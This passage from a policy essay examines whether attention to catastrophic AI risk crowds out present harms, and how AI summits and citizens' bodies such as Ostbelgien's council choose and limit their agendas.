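The headlines modestly increased people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. Six of the table's seven figures for immediate risks also rose slightly. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 points in the second study, is the only result that looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold.

The third study was a better test because it was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one per category. It found a small rise of 0.11 points instead of a drop. The published p-value before adjustment was 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.146 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40. On its own, this result is hard to reconcile with a drop as large as 0.42 points, but it can't rule out a drop of 0.1 points.

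People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. These results count against the distraction argument, at least for the general public. But the participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments can't show the effect of years of coverage. Hoes was cautious too, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

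### Meeting time, staff and money

A person can be very worried about two AI risks at once, but a committee with one free afternoon has to choose which to discuss. Its members could all be very worried about biased software and still spend the afternoon on loss of control. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people think about AI, similarly separates individuals from institutions. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of distraction in individuals, but says the result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

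Suppose a parliamentary committee holds 12 hearings on AI in a year, nine on present harms and three on catastrophic risk. The next year it doubles the number on catastrophic risk to six. If it still holds 12 in total, present harms get three fewer hearings. If the new interest in AI raises the total to 18, present harms get three more, even though their share falls from 75% to 67%. Public concern could be the same in both cases.

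At the Bletchley summit, present harms clearly got less attention than frontier risk. But the British government called the summit because it was worried about frontier AI. Without that worry, there might have been no summit, and so no session on present harms.

The changes at the American institute fit the distraction argument even less well. When NIST revised the list of skills it wanted from its research partners, it removed both "AI fairness" and "AI safety". It did so because a new administration disliked both terms, not because concern about catastrophe had pushed fairness off the list.

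The studies of hearings, news, consultations and research papers offer some evidence on whether companies steer attention between AI risks, but none settles the question. Leach recorded who testified and how they argued, but not what the senators would otherwise have discussed. Chalkidis and Søgaard counted papers and mentions in company documents, which are only a rough guide to how many people work on a risk. None of the studies tracked public budgets or how officials divided their working time between AI risks.

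A better study would compare similar bodies, as Crenson did with Gary and East Chicago. Researchers could choose legislative committees with similar records on AI, only some of which had been the target of a campaign on catastrophic risk or had been given a funded adviser on it. They could then count hearings, staff hours and spending on present harms for a few years before and after. If those fell, or grew more slowly, only in the committees with a campaign or adviser, the distraction argument would have the evidence it now lacks. The same design could test whether campaigns about present harms take time away from catastrophic risk, which researchers have studied even less.

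## When leaving a topic out is justified, and who should decide

Even if researchers made that comparison and found that hearings on catastrophic risk had taken time away from hearings on present harms, they wouldn't know whether the committees had chosen badly, because every agenda leaves something out. Carpenter (2023) argues in *Agenda Democracy* that restricting an agenda isn't undemocratic in itself, and that the public may be better off if some issues stay off it while others get attention.

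### The case for a short agenda

The argument for narrow agendas runs roughly like this:

1. A body has limited time and expertise.
2. If it concentrates on a few topics, its members are more likely to agree on something.
3. Some topics are so divisive that raising them would end cooperation on everything else.
4. Members can discuss the omitted topics elsewhere or later.
5. A body should therefore sometimes leave out important topics.

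Time for discussion is limited. Dahl (1998) calculated in *On Democracy* that a representative who gave ten minutes to each of 10,000 constituents would spend more than half the days of the year in those meetings. Expertise is scarce too, but a host partly decides which kinds are available by choosing whom to invite. If it invites only people who test models for a living, it can truthfully say that nobody present knows much about labour law, and give that as a reason to leave the topic out.

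Velasco and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as evidence that focus helps parties agree. They attribute its success partly to its clearly defined scope. But one success is weak evidence. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons also had a narrow subject, and the parties took 13 years to agree to start drafting. The Protocol's members also widened its scope, adding a fund for developing countries in 1990 and, in 2016, a group of chemicals that warm the climate but do little harm to ozone. A narrow start is easier to defend when members can widen the agenda later.

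*Gag Rules or The Politics of Omission* (Holmes, 1988) gives a longer defence of the premise about divisive topics. Holmes argues that people who keep quiet about a sensitive question can cooperate in ways they otherwise couldn't. His example is old friends in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who stay friends by not discussing Israel. He adds that one explosive issue can absorb everybody's attention if a discussion leader lets people raise it.

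The friends' silence about Israel seems harmless largely because either of them could bring it up tomorrow. But Holmes also mentions issues that people avoid because airing them would offend "prominent individuals", and that silence is harder to admire. Festenstein's *Self-Censorship for Democrats* (2018) distinguishes tact and tactical reticence from political self-censorship, in which someone holds back because of a problematic relationship of power. A delegate who avoids a topic to keep a negotiation on course is being tactical, but one who avoids it because her country depends on the host for computing power is censoring herself. The minutes would look the same in both cases. Festenstein thinks democracies should sometimes tolerate even self-censorship, because unrestrained speech can damage other people's standing in the discussion.

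A milder way to leave something out is what lawyers call an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do without settling why. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend such agreements to AI policy researchers, some of whom worry mainly about near-term harms and others about long-term ones. They think the method suits cases where a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent, and they credit it with helping to make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. Both groups of researchers could, for example, support a duty to report AI incidents, one because the reports might reveal discrimination and the other because they might reveal a model escaping control.

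This justifies less exclusion than it appears to. The two camps would keep their theories off the agenda, but incident reporting would be on it. A government that wants to drop the topic of discrimination from the agenda altogether can't appeal to the same idea. Stix and Maas rely on a handful of historical cases, such as the scientists who united against anti-ballistic missile systems and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. They accept that some of the circumstances were different.

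Whether leaving a topic out is justified therefore depends largely on whether members can actually discuss it elsewhere. The Europeans at Bletchley could do so with bias, but eight other countries could not because they had no seat in any of the forums that Britain named.

### The property holders' committee

Dahl asks us to imagine writing a constitution for an association whose members regard one another as equals. Everyone may speak, every vote counts the same, and everyone has a chance to learn about the options. A few members then propose that meetings may discuss only what an executive committee puts on the agenda, and that only the largest property holders may sit on it. All the other rules would stay in force, but the property holders could be fairly confident that the association would never act against their interests.

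Dahl concludes that members can be political equals only if they have final control of the agenda. They must have the "exclusive opportunity to decide how" matters get onto it and, if they choose, which ones. So they can let a committee or a chair set the agenda, provided they can take that power back. His criterion therefore allows a short agenda, as long as the members can reopen it.

Velasco and colleagues propose a core track for the AI summits that would set its own agenda. One possible criterion for membership is whether a country has the leading developers on its territory, which brings the proposal uncomfortably close to the property holders' scheme. The resemblance is imperfect because the summits can't bind countries outside the core group, and those countries could take part in a track of their own.

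Some people argue more broadly that anyone should be able to raise issues that affect them, whether or not they are members. This would include workers and borrowers who will never be delegates to a summit. Taken literally, the proposal is unworkable, because AI affects nearly everyone and no programme has room for billions of requests.

Carpenter offers a more practical test. He asks whether people whom an official agenda disfavours can effectively contest it, and whether a minority can get its issues considered if it is large or its rights are under threat. He also asks how far the agenda is from the one people want, and whether that gap is temporary or lasting. By this standard, there is little wrong with leaving bias off a summit's agenda one year and taking it up the next.

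### Bodies that are not democracies

Summits and companies fit Dahl's criterion poorly, as he recognised. He thought international organisations were highly unlikely to become democratic. Citizens struggle to control foreign policy even in established democracies, and he expected ministers, officials and business leaders to keep settling international questions by bargaining. He also saw no way to count every citizen equally without letting large countries steadily outvote small ones. Giving each government the same right to add a topic would treat governments equally, but some governments don't let their own citizens set the agenda at home.

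It isn't clear who a company's members are, since shareholders, employees and users could all claim to be. The experts on an advisory board are usually none of these. Dahl accepted that large differences in competence could justify limits on democracy in some associations, though he wanted people to challenge every undemocratic feature. For AI forums, his criterion is therefore more useful as a measure than as a requirement. A summit can let somebody other than the host add to its programme, even though it can't give the world's citizens final control of it.

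### When a major power threatens to walk out

Neither side of this argument has an easy answer when a government whose country is home to leading AI developers says it will leave if a certain topic goes on the agenda. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forum's existing agenda is worth 10 with that government present and 4 without it. The new topic would add 5 if the government stayed and 3 if it left.

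If the forum omits the topic, it gets 10. If it includes the topic, it gets 15 when the threat is a bluff and 7 when it is real. If the probability of a walk-out is p, the forum can expect 15 − 8p, which is more than 10 when p is below 5/8, or 62.5%. When the topic is that government's own conduct, discussing it without the government may be worth nothing. A walk-out then leaves the forum with 4 instead of 7, so it can expect 15 − 11p, and the limit falls to about 45%. With numbers like these, a forum that drops the topic is assuming that the threat is probably real.

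The calculation omits the effect on later negotiations. A government that gets its way by threatening to leave has a reason to do it again, and other governments will notice. A single total also doesn't show who is made worse off.

One grim example is the gag rule that the US House of Representatives adopted in the 1830s. Until 1844, the House refused to receive petitions for the abolition of slavery. *Causal inference and American political development* treats the rule as a partisan strategy to keep slavery off the congressional agenda. The rule may have brought the parties some peace, but enslaved people bore the harm, and they had no vote in the House. It also backfired, because opponents successfully presented it as an attack on white northerners' right to petition, which even those who cared little about abolition could resent. In 1844, many northern Democrats who had supported the rule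 gave in to voters and helped to rescind it.

This is a reason not to let the host decide how to respond to a threatened walk-out, though it does not mean that a forum should call every bluff. Under Dahl's criterion, the members would decide whether to risk the walk-out, and they could choose to leave the topic out. The omission would be easier to defend if it had an end date, and if the people affected could raise the topic in another forum where the same government had no veto.

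The UN's exclusion of military AI from its Dialogue meets some of these conditions, because the members adopted it themselves and can revisit it, and other forums handle the subject. However, no government is on record as threatening to leave over the issue. It is also less clear what the members got in return, since the United States later voted against appointing the scientific panel anyway.

### Four ways to plan a summit

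Velasco and colleagues compare four ways to set a summit's agenda. The AI summits still use the host-led model, in which one government chooses the topics and has a strong incentive to make the meeting a success. The host can also neglect unfinished work when it has other priorities, as France did with the safety policies that were left for later summits at Bletchley.

In parallel workstreams, businesses, civil society and other groups write their own agendas and send recommendations to the main meeting. The host gives up some control over topics but still decides who can attend which sessions. The hosts in Paris and New Delhi tried versions of this but kept many of the outsiders out of the most important sessions. Workstreams also take money and staff, which companies find more easily than charities do.

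Under coordinated succession, three consecutive hosts agree on a common framework, as EU governments do when they take turns chairing the Council of the EU. Britain's informal understanding with the next two hosts about safety didn't hold. A written plan might have done better, although the most powerful of the three hosts could dominate it. The EU's framework lasts 18 months because each of the three governments chairs for six months. Three annual summits span at least two years, which is a long time to keep an AI agenda fixed, so the hosts would have to revise their plan during that time.

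A steering committee can keep attention on long-term work and draw on experts from several countries. The Global Partnership on AI has used one, and Lucia Velasco, who has sat on it, warns with her co-authors that such a committee can be ineffective if its non-governmental members have only a token role. Their proposal combines a steering committee with coordinated succession, but the committee would consist of core members, and each host would keep final authority over what its summit produces. The committee could therefore secure a session on advanced AI, and the host could still write the summit's declaration about another topic.

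Two Google DeepMind employees and Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit, helped write this proposal. People close to the first summit's agenda therefore helped design the plan for preserving it, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### Requests, reasons and surveys

All four models leave most of the control with governments that host summits or belong to an inner group. A right of initiative would give the other participants some control, depending mainly on how many supporters it required. In Brussels, a topic can go to a joint committee of legislators and citizens if at least 1,000 residents support it, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Way clear for citizens' assemblies in Belgium*. At Bletchley, a similar rule could have let any seven of the 28 countries, a quarter of them, add a session. The eight countries with no seat in the alternative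 forums could then have added a full session on bias, if they had wanted one. If the rule had required half the countries, they would have needed six more to join them.

The host would keep its other controls, and powerful governments could gather sponsors by offering favours, so the right wouldn't help only weak delegations.

A host that publishes its reasons for refusing topics makes it easier to check how it uses its power over the agenda, though it keeps all of that power. Britain named specific forums when it explained why its summit was narrow, so anyone could check that reason against the forums' membership. If a host says only that the programme was full, critics can't check this unless the host also publishes the requests it turned down.

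A consultation may give the public no control over the agenda. The 1,500 submissions to the UN Dialogue had little visible effect on its list of topics. In the German city of Aachen, by contrast, residents rate a list of topics in an online survey, and the citizens' assembly takes up the one they rate highest, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Permanent citizens' assembly in Aachen*. Whoever prepares the list still has a good deal of power, and so does any group that can get its supporters to fill in the survey.

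### A council that chooses the questions

Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, separates choosing questions from debating them. In February 2019 its parliament voted to create a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people. An official draws the members by lot from former members of citizens' assemblies (Carnegie UK, *The Ostbelgien Model*, 2026). The Council picks a topic, and a new group of randomly selected residents debates it and makes recommendations. The recommendations aren't binding, but parliament must debate them twice within a year.

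The Council can also let the assembly that will debate a topic decide how to word it. In January 2023 it chose the integration of immigrants as a topic, which a member of the public had proposed. The Council thought the topic too broad for a few meetings but deliberately let the assembly narrow it, as *You can never do enough for integration* recounts.

Even this scheme sets limits on topics. Under Bürgerdialog's *Regeln*, the rules for public proposals, a topic should fall within the region's powers, affect as many residents as possible and allow several solutions. Keeping to the region's powers is sensible, because its politicians can't act on anything else. But the rules also discourage yes-or-no questions, which in an AI forum would include whether to build a system at all.

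*From citizens to parliamentarians, and back* (Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps, 2022) reports that residents submitted 23 topics in 2019. The Council put 13 of them out for signatures, and only two, care and inclusive education, collected the required 100. Parliament later dropped the threshold because proposals rarely met it, according to *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025).

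Parliament also gave itself a bigger role. At least one topic must now come from its Bureau, where the political groups plan parliament's own agenda. Pesch reported for the broadcaster BRF that the Council can choose from three proposals and that every party supported the changes. Parliament plans five assemblies per parliamentary term, so if the rule means one topic per term, politicians have reserved a fifth of the topics. Velghe and colleagues see an advantage in hearing from citizens before politicians legislate, but think parliament's control over the agenda needs watching.

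The recommendations have had some effect. One assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools, a later group argued for a total ban, and a total ban took effect in 2025. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* reports that parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in full or in modified form.

However, "modified" can describe both minor and major changes. *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*, by Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues, classified 44 recommendations from the first two assemblies. Politicians fully supported eight, judged that nine were already in place, and rejected nine. They partly supported the other 18, making major changes to 11 of them. Some of the changes altered what the citizens had been trying to achieve.

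Staff also gained influence over the debates. Gebauer and colleagues observed that both assemblies relied heavily on the moderator and the permanent secretary. The secretary drew up the shortlists of experts, almost all of them local, and the moderator summarized mainly the experts' points and generally disregarded the citizens'. Issues that no expert supported dropped out of the first assembly's draft, which narrowed the agenda whether or not anyone intended it.

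During the follow-up to the first assembly, several members left the Council because they found an elected official ill-prepared and unwilling to engage. Politicians then invited the Council to more committee meetings. The follow-up to the second assembly caused no major discontent, although politicians had refused nearly a third of its recommendations. Explanations and invitations may make a refusal easier to accept. That is good if the reasons are sound, but it can also leave people content with very little influence.

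| Remedy | Control it takes from the convener | How it worked | How somebody could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel workstreams | Some topics | Paris and New Delhi kept outsiders from key sessions | Well-funded groups dominate; the host ignores the results |
| Three successive hosts | Some topics | An informal understanding broke down at Paris | The most powerful host dictates the plan |
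| Steering committee | Many topics | The Global Partnership on AI used one; its effect is unclear | Core members keep out rivals' topics; outsiders are tokens |
| Right of initiative | The power to refuse a topic | In Ostbelgien, two of 13 topics met the signature threshold | Gatekeepers raise the threshold; strong states buy sponsors |
| Published reasons | None directly | Critics could check Britain's reason for its narrow summit | The convener gives vague reasons |
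| Open consultation | None, unless the result is binding | It changed little at the UN; Aachen's survey decides the topic | Someone slants the list; campaigns mobilise voters |
| Separate body to choose questions | Topics, sometimes wording | Ostbelgien's parliament adopted many recommendations, often with changes | Politicians reserve topics; staff choose the experts |

For most AI forums, the most effective and least burdensome approach would probably be to give members a right of initiative and publish a list of refused requests. The host could still plan a short programme, but the forum's members would make the final decision about what to leave out, and outsiders could see what members had asked for.

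A summit could also borrow part of the Ostbelgien model by drawing 24 people by lot from those who attended earlier summits and letting them choose two sessions for the next one. The host would plan the rest. Because earlier hosts chose those attendees, the lottery would leave out the same groups they did, such as the trade unions at Bletchley, unless it reserved places for them. A summit also has no parliament that must reply within a year, so the governments attending would have to promise an answer before the draw.
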